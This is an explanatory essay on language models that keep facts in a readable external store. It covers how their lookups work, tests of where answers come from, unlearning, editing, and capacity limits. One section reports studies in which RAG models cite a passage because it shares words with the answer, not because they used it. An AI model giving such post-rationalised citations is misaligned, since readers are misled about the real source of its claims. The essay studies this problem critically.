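When a user types "Napoleon was born in", the model itself writes a lookup request. A small encoder, separate from the language model, converts the request into a vector, and the program compares it with the entries' vectors. The program then inserts the matching entry's value, and the model copies "Ajaccio" into the sentence.

When no entry is similar enough, the program normally inserts the word "unknown", but the model has not been trained in what to write after it. It might write that Napoleon's birthplace is unknown, or it might name a town. Zhao and colleagues leave this for future work.

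A successful match can also mislead, because the program inserts the value without the name of the entry it came from. If it matched the entry for Napoleon III, the text would read (Napoleon, place of birth) → Paris, a triple that may not be in the database. A reader would need the program's record of which entry it used to discover the mistake.

Such mismatches appear in sample biographies of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura. In one, Zhao and colleagues' model queried the database for (Ko Itakura, Joined Club Year), got back the club name "Kawasaki Frontale" and wrote "2013". A later query for his first match as a starter returned "Uruguay", and the model wrote "September". No entry supplied the year or the month, so both must have come from the weights. The reader can see that the query for a year didn't return one, whereas in an ordinary model's biography "2013" would look as trustworthy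 as any other date.

One way to prevent bad matches is to let the model write only requests that exist in the database. As the model writes each token, the program blocks every continuation that doesn't lead to a stored entry, so the displayed request always names a real one. But when Zhao and colleagues tested this, the share of supported facts in generated biographies fell from 31.9% to 23.5% in the larger model and from 30.6% to 23.0% in the smaller one. They suspect the database was too small for such a strict rule and expect the method to improve with scale. For now, they use approximate matching, which is more accurate but makes the displayed request a less reliable guide to the entry.

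### A request without words

An LMLM stores facts only as triples, and its requests contain only an entity and a relation, which leaves out most of what the model has just read. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, first posted in July 2026) removes both restrictions. When the text calls for a fact, the model writes a single marker, and the program searches for the stored entry whose vector is closest to the model's internal vector at that marker. This query vector can reflect all the preceding text. It consists of 960 numbers in the larger of the two model sizes, which has 360 million parameters.

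The program inserts the entry's text, so the store is still readable. An entry can be any short phrase from a document. For example, one fact about the writer Darcy Frey in the annotation instructions is "spent nine months with the Abraham Lincoln High School basketball team", which would be awkward to express as a triple.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro annotated a sample of 60,000 documents in pieces of 512 tokens, because its annotations became much worse on longer inputs. Running such a model over a whole training corpus would cost too much, so two small models were trained to imitate it. The first, lil-lab's *CoLMLM-Fact-Span-Annotator*, released by the Cornell researchers, labels every token as the beginning of a fact, the continuation of one, or neither. Given "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes", it marks "Warsaw", "1867" and "two Nobel Prizes". The second, lil-lab's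 *CoLMLM-Question-Generator*, then writes the question that each phrase answers and a paraphrase of the answer.

The paraphrase takes the place of the store's reply and the original wording follows it, so the model learns to restate what it receives instead of copying it. In one sample output, the store returned "monthly" and the model wrote "once a month". The model needs to be able to do this because the entry may come from a document with different wording, such as a date with the day and month reversed.

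Gemini's instructions were also more selective than GPT-4o's. Gemini had to pick out facts that someone might type into a search engine, such as the date of the Battle of Gettysburg, and exclude anything an educated adult would know, such as Paris being the capital of France. Co-LMLM is therefore meant to keep common knowledge in its weights, so someone who doesn't find a famous fact in the store can't conclude that the model lacks it.

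### Teaching the vector where to point

Predicting the next token doesn't teach a model to place its query vector near the right entry. Feldman and colleagues therefore added a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for telling the right match apart from wrong ones. The questions from the annotation stage serve as the targets. A contrastive loss usually has this form:

$$L_{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(q_i,k_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\text{sim}(q_i,k_j)/\tau)}$$

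Here $q_i$ is the query vector at the marker for fact $i$, $k_i$ is the vector for the question that the fact answers, and the other $k_j$ are vectors for questions about other facts. The function sim measures how similar two vectors are, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Training minimises the masked loss plus a quarter of the contrastive loss, so the model learns to write text and to search at the same time.

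Suppose the query after "Napoleon was born in" has an invented similarity of 0.8 to "Where was Napoleon born?", 0.7 to "Where was Napoleon III born?" and 0.3 to "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?". At the temperature Feldman and colleagues used, 0.07, the fraction in the formula is 0.81 and the loss is 0.22. Training then pushes the query away from the question about Napoleon III about 300 times as strongly as from the one about the tower. At a temperature of 1, it would push only about 1.5 times as strongly. The low temperature therefore concentrates training on the wrong questions most similar to the query, which the program is most likely to retrieve by mistake later.

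So Co-LMLM learns from written questions but does not write any. After training, it searches 240 million entries from Wikipedia, or 2.2 billion when the researchers add FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The researchers compress the stored vectors to fit them into memory, which may itself cause some wrong matches. lil-lab has released the larger model as *CoLMLM-360M-FW*, for use with a released index, so outsiders can test it.

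### What a reader can see

Someone who wants to check an answer can see different things in the two designs.

| | LMLM | Co-LMLM |
|---|---|---|
| The question the model asked | Two phrases: (Napoleon, place of birth) | A vector |
| The entry | A triple, which makes sense on its own | A phrase such as "Ajaccio", which needs context |
| The source | Not part of the triple | The document that contained the phrase |
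| The reason for the match | Similar wording, which a person can judge | Closeness of two learned vectors |
| A failed lookup | Usually the word "unknown" | No entry; the model continues from its weights |

Co-LMLM's main advantage is that it can point readers to a source. Its phrases come from particular documents, so a reader who doubts "Ajaccio" can be sent to an article about Napoleon to look for evidence. An LMLM's triple is clearer but offers nothing further to read. Triples also come from documents, though, so developers could attach a source to each one and still use written requests.

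The loss of a readable query is harder to repair. When a user asked Co-LMLM who directed the film *The Photo*, the store returned "Philip Tannura, A.S.C.", the name of a cinematographer, and then several phrases about a photographic magazine. A reader can tell that the magazine is irrelevant, but not whether the mistake lies in the query, which may have represented photography in general, or in the search, which may have returned a poor match for a good query. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the retriever matched on the word "Photo". That is plausible, but it is a guess from the results, because nobody can read the query. With an LMLM, one could check whether the query was for the director of *The Photo*.

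Displaying the question that the annotation stage wrote for each entry would help. If the program returned "Paris" together with "Where was Napoleon III born?", a reader would see that the entry was about the wrong emperor. The reader would still not see the question the model asked.

When asked for the author of *Rage*, Co-LMLM retrieved Bob Woodward, but the test's answer was Jonathan Kellerman. At least five books have that title, so an LMLM's written request for (Rage, author) would be just as ambiguous.

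### Does asking in words make the model worse?

Feldman and colleagues trained a variant called LMLM-Asker on the same annotated text. Before each fact, it writes a question of about 13 tokens in ordinary language, which the program uses to search. A person can read both the question and the reply, so there would be little reason to use vectors if the variant worked as well as Co-LMLM.

LMLM-Asker did much worse than Co-LMLM, scoring 15.4 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA compared with 36.9. It took 28.6 milliseconds to prepare each query, almost all of it spent writing the question, while Co-LMLM took 2.2. Neither time includes the search itself.

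The difference in time comes directly from writing the question, but the difference in accuracy has several possible causes. LMLM-Asker's questions go through a separate, general-purpose encoder, whereas Co-LMLM's query comes from a model trained for this kind of search. An encoder trained with the same contrastive loss might find better matches for the same written questions. Until someone tests this, it is unclear how much of LMLM-Asker's 21.5-point deficit is unavoidable when queries are human-readable.

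The gap also varies with the test. It was only 7.4 points on PopQA, whose questions typically name one thing and ask for one of its attributes, such as the author of a book. A short written question can express nearly everything relevant in these cases. TriviaQA's questions are often more roundabout, so a vector that reflects the full text helps more.

Another comparison suggests that written requests can work well when the fact is simple. Feldman and colleagues rebuilt the original LMLM with a better annotating model and full-length documents, because the first version cut each document at 1,024 tokens and lost about half of the text. At 360 million parameters, the rebuilt LMLM and Co-LMLM both scored 47.4 on T-REx, a test of completing short factual statements, although Co-LMLM was far ahead on TriviaQA. LMLM-Asker trailed Co-LMLM by 16 points on T-REx. The two comparisons used different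 training data, but together they make it unlikely that readability alone explains LMLM-Asker's poor result.

### How accurate are the annotations?

Both designs depend on machine-made annotations, and mistakes in them can affect the store, the training or both. Feldman and colleagues checked the annotations on roughly the first 512 tokens of 25 Wikipedia articles that their annotating models had not trained on. Claude Opus 5 judged each of the 790 annotations and searched the articles for facts that the models had missed. The researchers themselves then examined several of the documents.

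| What had to be right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The marked phrase, the question and the answer | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Only that the phrase marked a real fact, not a duplicate | 89.1% | 97.4% |

Precision is the share of annotations that were correct, and recall is the share of the facts in the text that the annotations captured.

The annotations had a precision of 76.1%, but most of the errors didn't put false information in the store. The most common error was marking something that wasn't really a fact worth looking up, which clutters the store and teaches the model to make pointless requests. Other annotations marked a phrase that was slightly too long or too short. Questions that didn't match their answers, together with faulty paraphrases, accounted for 19% of the errors, or about 36 of the 790 annotations. So roughly one annotation in 20 gave a reader or the search program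 a wrong question-answer pair.

Some generated questions, which made up 8.5% of the errors, revealed facts that the text hadn't reached yet. One article stated that Arun Kumar Sharma became an assistant lecturer in 1948 and mentioned only later that he became a reader, a more senior post, in 1962. The question asked what position he held before becoming a reader. To match it, the query vector would have to encode the later promotion, which the model could do only by storing that promotion in its weights. GPT-4o's tendency to look ahead caused the same kind of problem in the first design.

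Missed facts are rarer, but even a low miss rate can leave a model many chances to memorise a common fact. The annotating models failed to detect 19 of the 723 facts, or 2.6%. If a corpus mentioned Napoleon's birthplace 1,000 times and the models missed it at that rate, about 26 mentions would remain unmasked during training. The most famous facts are therefore the most likely to remain in the weights, even when the annotations catch nearly every mention.

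The check also covered only Wikipedia. When the store grows to 2.2 billion entries, almost 90% of them come from web pages, which are less uniform and may be harder to annotate. Zhao and colleagues report no comparable figure for the triples in the first database, so these tests don't show which store is more accurate.

### When to look something up

A store of facts, however good, helps only if the model consults it. In both designs, the model initiates lookups itself, and it learns where to do so from the annotated text.

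Zhao and colleagues influenced when their model looked facts up. When it wrote biographies, they added 5.0 to the score of the marker that opens a lookup, which multiplies the odds of a lookup at any point by about 148. On T-REx, they forced a lookup where the missing word belonged. Their results therefore show what the model can do with lookups, but are weaker evidence of how well it would choose when to use them by itself.

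Feldman and colleagues measured how the timing of lookups affected Co-LMLM's scores. In their standard tests, the model decided when to search. They then repeated the tests but forced a lookup at the end of every question, with the model still supplying the query vector. This raised the TriviaQA score of the model trained on web pages from 36.9 to 43.3, so it could evidently have found many answers that it hadn't searched for.

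The benefit was smaller on a version of PopQA with 1,399 questions about obscure subjects. Forcing a lookup corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 2.7 percentage points. One likely reason for the new errors is that the model often starts a sentence, such as "The author of the book is", before it searches. Those words indicate what kind of fact comes next, and they are missing when the lookup is forced straight after the question.

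Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of the PopQA answers and found 45 errors, most of which came from failed retrieval rather than poor timing. In 32 of them, the model searched at the right point but the store returned nothing that contained the answer. In 12, the model never searched for the right fact, and forcing a lookup fixed half of these. In the remaining one, it received the correct answer but didn't use it. ExplicitLM, by contrast, got 19% of its object-prediction questions wrong even when the researchers gave it the ideal entry. A model seems to use retrieved words much more easily when they are inserted into the text, where it has been trained to restate them, than when they are inserted in the middle of the network's calculations.

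One of the 12 was about the silent film *Mary's Ankle*. When asked for the screenwriter, Co-LMLM looked up the year, genre and director, and wrote a sentence containing all three. It never looked up the screenwriter, although a forced lookup found the name. Forcing a lookup works in a test like this because the answer should come straight after the question. In a biography or an essay, a fact could be needed at any word, and forcing a lookup at every word would bring back the constant searching that LMLMs were meant to avoid.

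## Testing whether the answer comes from the readable entry

When Co-LMLM writes that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio, its log may show that the program inserted the entry "Ajaccio" just before. Like ExplicitLM's log, it doesn't show whether the model would have given the same answer without the entry. To find out what an answer depends on, researchers have to alter the store and see whether the answer changes.

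### Three ways to interfere with a store

Researchers can switch off the whole store, delete an entry or replace it with a false one.

| Test | Result if the answer depends on the store | What can mislead the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the store off | Scores fall | The model may know a fact but fail to write it without a lookup |
| Delete "Ajaccio" | The model stops naming the town | Another entry may supply the same town, or a wrong one |
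| Change "Ajaccio" to "Bastia" | The model answers "Bastia" | The weights may still hold "Ajaccio" |

Switching the store off is easy and covers thousands of questions at once, but it gives only an average. It also removes both the facts and the inserted material that the model has learned to expect. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (Bochkov, 2026) separated these effects in a small experimental system that reads from an outside document memory. The average loss on the answer's tokens was 7.25 with no evidence, 6.69 with retrieved evidence and 6.77 with wrong evidence, so about 86% of the improvement came from supplying any evidence at all. The system was weak and got no answer exactly right in that run, so the percentage probably doesn't carry over to LMLMs. But the published switch-off tests of LMLM and Co-LMLM have no wrong-entry control, so a drop in their scores could partly reflect the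 missing insertion instead of the missing fact.

Deleting an entry tests a single fact only if the researcher deletes every copy of it. Co-LMLM's store gets a new entry each time the annotating model marks a phrase. If a thousand passages give Napoleon's birthplace, the store may hold about a thousand entries for it, and if one is removed, the program retrieves another. Once they are all gone, the closest remaining entry might be Napoleon III's, and the model would write "Paris". *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), which describes another model with a store of facts, lists this kind of error among the limitations of its design. As a store grows, more entries could match each query, and the program becomes more likely to retrieve a wrong fact and accept it.

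Replacing an entry with a false one gives the clearest evidence about the source of a single answer, because the store then conflicts with the weights. If the model still says "Ajaccio" after the entry is deleted, the answer could have come from the weights or from a copy that the researcher missed. If it says "Bastia" after the entry is changed to "Bastia", the answer almost certainly came from the store. The weights may still encode Ajaccio, since a model can follow the store when it contains a relevant entry and fall back on its weights when it doesn't. Deletion tests whether the model can still answer without the entry.

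### Scores with the store off

Zhao and colleagues switched the database off for LMLMs of four sizes. The largest, with 382 million parameters, fell from 58.1 to 38.5 on T-REx, below the 52.0 of an ordinary model with the same architecture and training text. At all four sizes, the LMLM without its database scored 8.5 to 13.5 points below the ordinary model. Without the database, the share of supported facts in the LMLM's biographies fell below the ordinary model's share at the two larger sizes but stayed slightly above it at the two smaller ones.

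Feldman and colleagues made lookups practically impossible in Co-LMLM by subtracting 100 from the score of every marker that opens or closes one, so the model had to write plain text. The table shows the 360-million-parameter version they trained on web pages. SimpleQA is a set of 1,000 deliberately difficult questions with short answers.

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM, store on | Co-LMLM, store off |
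|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| Supported facts in biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The last two columns measure how much Co-LMLM relies on lookups, and the drops are large on every test. These drops don't show whether the weights also contain the facts. Testing that requires comparing Co-LMLM with its store off to the ordinary model, which shows how much a network of this size memorises from the same text when nobody tries to prevent it.

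On T-REx, Co-LMLM without its store scored 17 points below the ordinary model. The gaps were similar for the two smaller or less extensively trained versions, at 16.5 and 18.9 points. This is decent evidence that masking kept many facts out of the weights. On TriviaQA, Co-LMLM without its store scored half as high as the ordinary model, which also supports this conclusion.

PopQA is much less informative because its questions concern subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. The ordinary model could answer few of them, so there was little memorised knowledge for masking to keep out. Co-LMLM's 17.3 is close to the ordinary model's 18.9, which has a margin of error of about two points, but this doesn't show that masking failed. SimpleQA is even less informative, because the ordinary model got almost everything wrong.

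Even the T-REx result has two possible explanations. "Ajaccio" may be missing from the model's weights, or it may be there but the model fails to produce it when the lookup is blocked. Nearly every fact in training came straight after a lookup, so the model has had little practice at writing facts without one. A stricter test would briefly train the model to answer one set of questions without lookups, then ask it a different set. If its score on the second set jumped toward the ordinary model's, many of the facts must have been in the weights all along.

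The biographies give the opposite result. With the store off, 16.2% of the facts in Co-LMLM's biographies were supported, compared with 11.9% for the ordinary model. The versions trained only on Wikipedia scored 18.0% and 18.7%, against 10.4% and 10.0% for their ordinary counterparts. The weights may hold more about people than T-REx suggests, or Co-LMLM may have learned to leave specific details to the store and so write vaguer sentences without it. Vaguer sentences could raise the score because it measures the share of stated facts that are supported. A biography that says only that Napoleon was a French ruler would score higher than one that gives five wrong dates. Comparing how many facts each model stated would help to separate these explanations.

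### What stays in the weights

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in their models' weights, and that better tests for it are needed. A T-REx score of 33.3 or 38.5 without a store doesn't directly measure this knowledge, because some of the answers are easy to guess. In one item, the model has to complete "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" with a word such as "actor". A model with no information about Sahni in its weights could get this right, especially since the main scoring method accepts the answer anywhere in the first five content words.

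Famous facts are more likely than obscure ones to remain in the model's weights, because the annotating models have more chances to miss a mention. An average over all questions can hide this difference. Testing with the store switched off, and grouping the questions by how often the training text mentions each fact, would show whether the residual knowledge is concentrated among frequently mentioned facts.

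Knowledge that remains in the model's weights affects ordinary use as well as tests. If no entry in Co-LMLM's store reaches a similarity of 0.7, the program drops the lookup and the model continues from its weights. Zhao and colleagues used a similar rule on T-REx, with a threshold of 0.6. The scores with the store on therefore include some answers that the store didn't supply. Zhao and colleagues also inspected 50 T-REx examples by hand and found that the database lacked the necessary entry in 10% of them.

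This kind of fallback does little harm to transparency as long as the display makes clear that no entry was found. A reader would see "Ajaccio" with no entry beside it and know to check it elsewhere. It is more serious when the answer comes from the weights but a matching entry is shown beside it, because the reader then has no reason to suspect that the entry wasn't the source. This can be detected only when the entry and the weights disagree.

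### Deleting invented authors

People sometimes want a model to forget a fact entirely, for instance because it is private. Researchers call this unlearning, and TOFU is a standard benchmark for it. TOFU contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. In the version the Cornell researchers used, a model first learns about all 200 authors and then has to forget ten of them, or 5%.

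The benchmark compares the result with a second model that never learned about those ten authors. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for differences between the two models' behaviour on the 200 questions about the ten authors. A p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass, because the test has failed to find a clear difference. This is stricter than checking that the right answers have disappeared, because a model that produced nonsense about the ten authors would fail. The second model would write a sensible sentence with a made-up answer.

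A separate utility score measures how well the model still answers questions about the other 190 invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world. The score averages the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers, the probability the model gives to the correct answers, and how that probability compares with the probability it gives to wrong answers.

Zhao and colleagues compared deletion with several methods that change the weights. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model further to push it away from the answers it should forget. Gradient ascent, a cruder method, reverses the usual training step on those answers. Every row except the last uses Llama 3.2 1B as the underlying model.

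| Model | Utility | Forget quality (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before forgetting | 0.60 | about $10^{-13}$ |
| Ordinary model that never learned the ten authors | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | about $10^{-119}$ |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.58 | about $10^{-100}$ |
| NPO | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| LMLM method, entries deleted | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| LMLM with 382 million parameters, entries deleted | 0.43 | 0.70 |

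NPO passed the forgetting test but lost a quarter of the model's utility, while SimNPO preserved utility but failed the test. Only deletion passed without damaging the model, and it needed no further training. Feldman and colleagues report the same outcome for Co-LMLM after adding the authors' biographies to its store, training it on the questions and then deleting the entries for the ten authors.

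The LMLM rows start from different levels of utility, so their scores shouldn't be ranked against NPO's. The relevant test is whether a model's own utility falls after the deletion, and Zhao and colleagues found that it didn't. Two of the three parts of the score also depend on the probabilities a model gives to an answer. For LMLMs, the researchers calculated these probabilities on annotated text and left out the looked-up values, so they acknowledge that the figures aren't directly comparable with those of ordinary models. The two passing p-values for LMLMs shouldn't be ranked either, because a value of 0.70 doesn't mean that one model forgot more thoroughly than another with 0.31.

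The result is good evidence that a model can learn to use new facts without storing them in its weights. However, invented authors are a much easier case than Napoleon, because the original training data never mentioned them and so the weights held no earlier version of the facts. This difference matters for the first LMLM in the table, which began as an ordinary Llama model. Masking kept it from memorising the new authors, but could not have removed any facts about real authors already stored in Llama's weights.

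This database was also unusually tidy. GPT-4o annotated all 4,000 question-answer pairs, rather than the smaller model used for the main corpus. The researchers also assumed that the database contained all the invented facts, and they knew which entries belonged to which author. To delete Napoleon's birthplace from the main database, someone would have to search under "place of birth", "birthplace" and whatever else the annotating model called the relation. If the annotating model had left a copy of the fact in ordinary text, the language model's weights would have been trained on it, and deleting the database entries wouldn't undo that.

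A harder version of TOFU would use real people who appear in many documents. Researchers would delete every entry about them that a careful search could find, then compare the model with one whose training text never mentioned them. This would require training a second model from scratch, which is expensive but feasible for models as small as these.

### Whether the rest of the answer follows an edit

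After an edit that changes Napoleon's birthplace to Bastia, asking which airport is nearest to his birthplace tests whether the model uses the new town consistently. The model can answer with two lookups, one that returns "Bastia" and one that returns the airport nearest to Bastia. With only the first lookup, it has to get the airport from its weights.

Zhao and colleagues tested chains like this on MQuAKE-Remastered, a benchmark that changes facts and then asks questions whose answers depend on the changes. They first trained an LMLM with 382 million parameters on 5,334 such questions, using a database of the original facts, so that it learned to answer in several lookups. They then edited the database without changing the weights and asked 1,000 new questions. The model gave the answer required by the edits 69.6% of the time. Two earlier methods for editing knowledge, GWalk and MeLLo, had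 scored 61.8% and 19.3% with a model of 7 billion parameters.

This is the closest published test to replacing entries with false ones, and the result is encouraging. In most cases, changing one line of text also changed a conclusion that the line didn't state. The researchers call the setting an upper bound because the database was the benchmark's own collection of facts, which contained what each question needed in a consistent format. In a database built by an annotating model, with 8.5 million relation names, the second lookup would have many more chances to fail.

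The remaining 30.4% is also hard to interpret. The model could have ignored an edited entry, made a bad request or failed to connect the steps. Its accuracy on the same kind of question before any edits would help, because a model that already got 30% wrong would have followed the edits almost perfectly. Without that figure, it is unclear how often the model answered from its weights instead of the store.

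A chain of lookups can't produce some consequences of an edit. If the database also contains (Ajaccio, famous native) → Napoleon, changing Napoleon's birthplace to Bastia leaves that entry unchanged. The system would then give Bastia as Napoleon's birthplace and Napoleon as Ajaccio's most famous native. Editing a fact in the weights causes the same inconsistency, but with readable entries the editor can at least search for "Napoleon" and "Ajaccio" to find the lines that still need correcting.

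Co-LMLM's answer could also differ in meaning from an edited entry, because the model is trained to restate the retrieved phrase in different words. Feldman and colleagues tested deleting entries but not replacing them, so it isn't known how reliably the model would preserve the meaning of a false phrase when rewording it.

### When the document and the weights agree

The source of an answer is harder to identify in a RAG system because nobody has tried to keep the facts out of the model's weights. When the system retrieves a correct document and answers correctly, the answer could have come from the document or the weights. Zhao and colleagues point out that changing what a RAG system says may therefore take retraining, or careful prompting to override what the model has memorised.

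Feldman and colleagues' scores give a rough idea of the difference. The ordinary model in the table above answered 18.6% of the TriviaQA questions without documents and 42.5% when a search supplied four passages. Up to 44% of its correct answers with documents could therefore have come from the weights. For Co-LMLM, the same calculation with the store on and off gives 25%. Both figures are upper limits, because a model may use a document even when it could have answered without one.

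Many RAG systems add a citation to each sentence. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) argue that these citations are weaker evidence of where an answer came from than people assume. They call a citation correct if the document supports the sentence, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote.

The paper's example is a question about the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that has the answer stored in its weights could write "Berlin" without using either document, then look for one to cite. If it picks the first, the citation is correct but post-rationalised, and a reader who checked it would see that the document supports the answer but couldn't tell that the model hadn't used it. If it picks the nightlife document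 because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is both post-rationalised and incorrect.

### Moving a citation with four words

Wallat and colleagues designed an experiment to detect post-rationalised citations and concluded that up to 57% of the citations they tested were unfaithful. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes the procedure in three steps.

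1. The model answers a question from a set of retrieved passages and cites a passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy a few words from one of those sentences into a passage that the model did not cite for it. They leave the original passage in place.
3. They ask again and check whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

In one case, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available and the added words contained nothing the model hadn't already written.

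Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in September 2026 with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. They ran the model again without the added words and subtracted how often it cited the passage anyway. This made no difference in the main version of the experiment, because removing the words restores the original input, in which the model hadn't cited the passage for the sentence in question.

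In another version, the researchers added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. This lowered the rate at which the model cited the passage anywhere in its new answer from 100% to 79–90%. The original rate was 100% because the researchers had selected passages that were already cited in the answer. Without this control, the 79–90% rate would have looked like strong evidence of unfaithful citation.

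The table gives the main version's results for Qwen2.5-7B. NQ, HAGRID and QAMPARI are question sets based on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses web pages.

| Questions | Citations that moved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| NQ | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the result as about one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based questions. That is about right for HAGRID and NQ, but the rate was one in eleven on QAMPARI and 12.9%, or about one in eight, across all three sets.

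The gap between 57% and 14% doesn't show that citations have become more faithful since 2024, because the two studies used different models and chose the copied words differently. The 57% is an "up to" figure, so it describes the worst result. It also covers only answers in which the copied words reappeared, a restriction Khan and Bhuyan consider a mistake. In their control runs, the four words appeared in 60–74% of answers even when nobody had added them to a passage. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small model by current standards, and neither study measured how often the systems most people now use would behave this way.

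Training a model to find correct answers didn't help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. The study could detect a change of about seven percentage points, so smaller improvements remain possible. This result makes sense because the reward was the same whether an agent cited the passage it had used or another one.

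It is not entirely clear what a moved citation proves. Once the cartoon summary contains "Heath Ledger plays the", the model may draw on those words in the second run, and citing the summary would then be faithful in a narrow sense, though still a poor choice. The experiment shows most clearly that a model can cite a source because its words match, even when a better source is available. It doesn't directly show that the first citation, to the article about Ledger, was unfaithful. The true rate of unfaithful citations could also be higher than 14%, since a model that answered from its weights might cite the article in both runs. Removing the article and checking whether the answer changes would come closer to the definition used by Wallat and colleagues. But if the model used the article and could also have answered from its weights, the answer would stay the same, and the test would wrongly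 suggest that the model hadn't used the article.

### One misused entry among 45 errors

LMLMs avoid one cause of post-rationalised citations. In a RAG system, the model writes its own citations and can add them after it has settled on an answer. In an LMLM, the program inserts the entry before the model writes the fact, and records which entry it inserted. The record of what the model received is therefore reliable, regardless of how the model used it.

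Of the 45 errors in the 100 PopQA answers that Feldman and colleagues examined, only one came from misusing a correct entry. Although one in 45 sounds far better than one in seven, it does not establish that Co-LMLM almost always uses its entries properly.

The two figures measure different things, however. In the other 44 errors, the model had no correct entry to use, so they can't show how it treats correct entries. The relevant cases are the one remaining error and the 55 correct answers, and nobody checked where those 55 answers came from. If Co-LMLM had retrieved "Ajaccio" but written "Ajaccio" from its weights, or retrieved "Paris" and written "Ajaccio" anyway, the researchers would have counted the answer as correct. Both would be failures of faithfulness that a list of errors can't show.

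Some of the errors provide useful evidence, because the wrong entries for the film *The Photo* and the book *Rage* acted as accidental replacement tests, and the model followed both. But a set of errors would be expected to include cases where the model followed a wrong entry, and it could not include cases where the model ignored one and answered correctly.

The switch-off test gives a better estimate. Co-LMLM answered 50.6% of PopQA questions correctly with its store and 17.3% without it. Even if it answered all of that 17.3% correctly in both conditions, at least about two-thirds of its correct answers with the store depended on looking something up. That is a respectable minimum for a test about obscure subjects, but it leaves up to about a third of the correct answers unexplained, and that share could be much larger for famous subjects. To narrow the estimate, researchers could replace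 each phrase retrieved for a correctly answered question with a false one of the same kind and count how many answers change to match.

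## What readable memory costs in accuracy, capacity and speed

The main practical argument for a readable store is that it can grow without making the network larger, so the weights, which have limited room, don't have to hold every fact. But the system then needs a big index, extra tokens and a search at every lookup. It also has no obvious place for knowledge that people can't write down as short facts.

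### How much fits in the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one town out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people with random attributes, such as a birth date and a university. Because the models could not guess random attributes from general patterns, the researchers could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to reach its accuracy.

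The ratio stayed near two across many model sizes and several architectures when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, it fell to about one. Junk text did far more damage, cutting the useful knowledge stored at 100 exposures by a factor of about 20 when it made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. Putting a marker similar to a website's name before the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two.

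At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, but also a seemingly much less optimistic estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters. The Wikidata estimate and Allen-Zhu and Li's can both be roughly right, because the Wikidata estimate concerns a different collection and only 100 passes through it.

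### The proof that lookup escapes the limit

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved that the number of parameters limits recall from the weights but not recall by lookup. Take a set of names $\mathcal{N}$ and a set of attributes $\mathcal{A}$, where attribute $a$ has $|\mathcal{V}_a|$ possible values. If a model has $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each and must be able to learn any assignment of values to names, then

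$$P\ \ge\ \frac{|\mathcal{N}|}{b}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\log_2|\mathcal{V}_a|$$

The proof is a counting argument. The parameters have at most $2^{bP}$ different settings, and there are $\left(\prod_a|\mathcal{V}_a|\right)^{|\mathcal{N}|}$ possible databases. Each setting produces only one set of answers, so each database requires a different setting. There must therefore be at least as many settings as databases, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

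For example, each person in the paper's experiments has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. These attributes take 2.8, 14.0, 7.7 and 6.6 bits respectively, or about 31.2 bits per person. A million people therefore take 31.2 million bits, which requires at least 1.95 million 16-bit parameters. At the two bits per parameter that models seem to achieve in practice, a million people require 15.6 million parameters and ten million people require 156 million.

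Houliston and colleagues designed a transformer for lookup by hand. It recognises the attribute in the question, copies the name into a request and copies the returned value into the answer. The design needs at most eight layers, and its size grows at most with the square of the number of attributes. Its size does not depend on the number of people.

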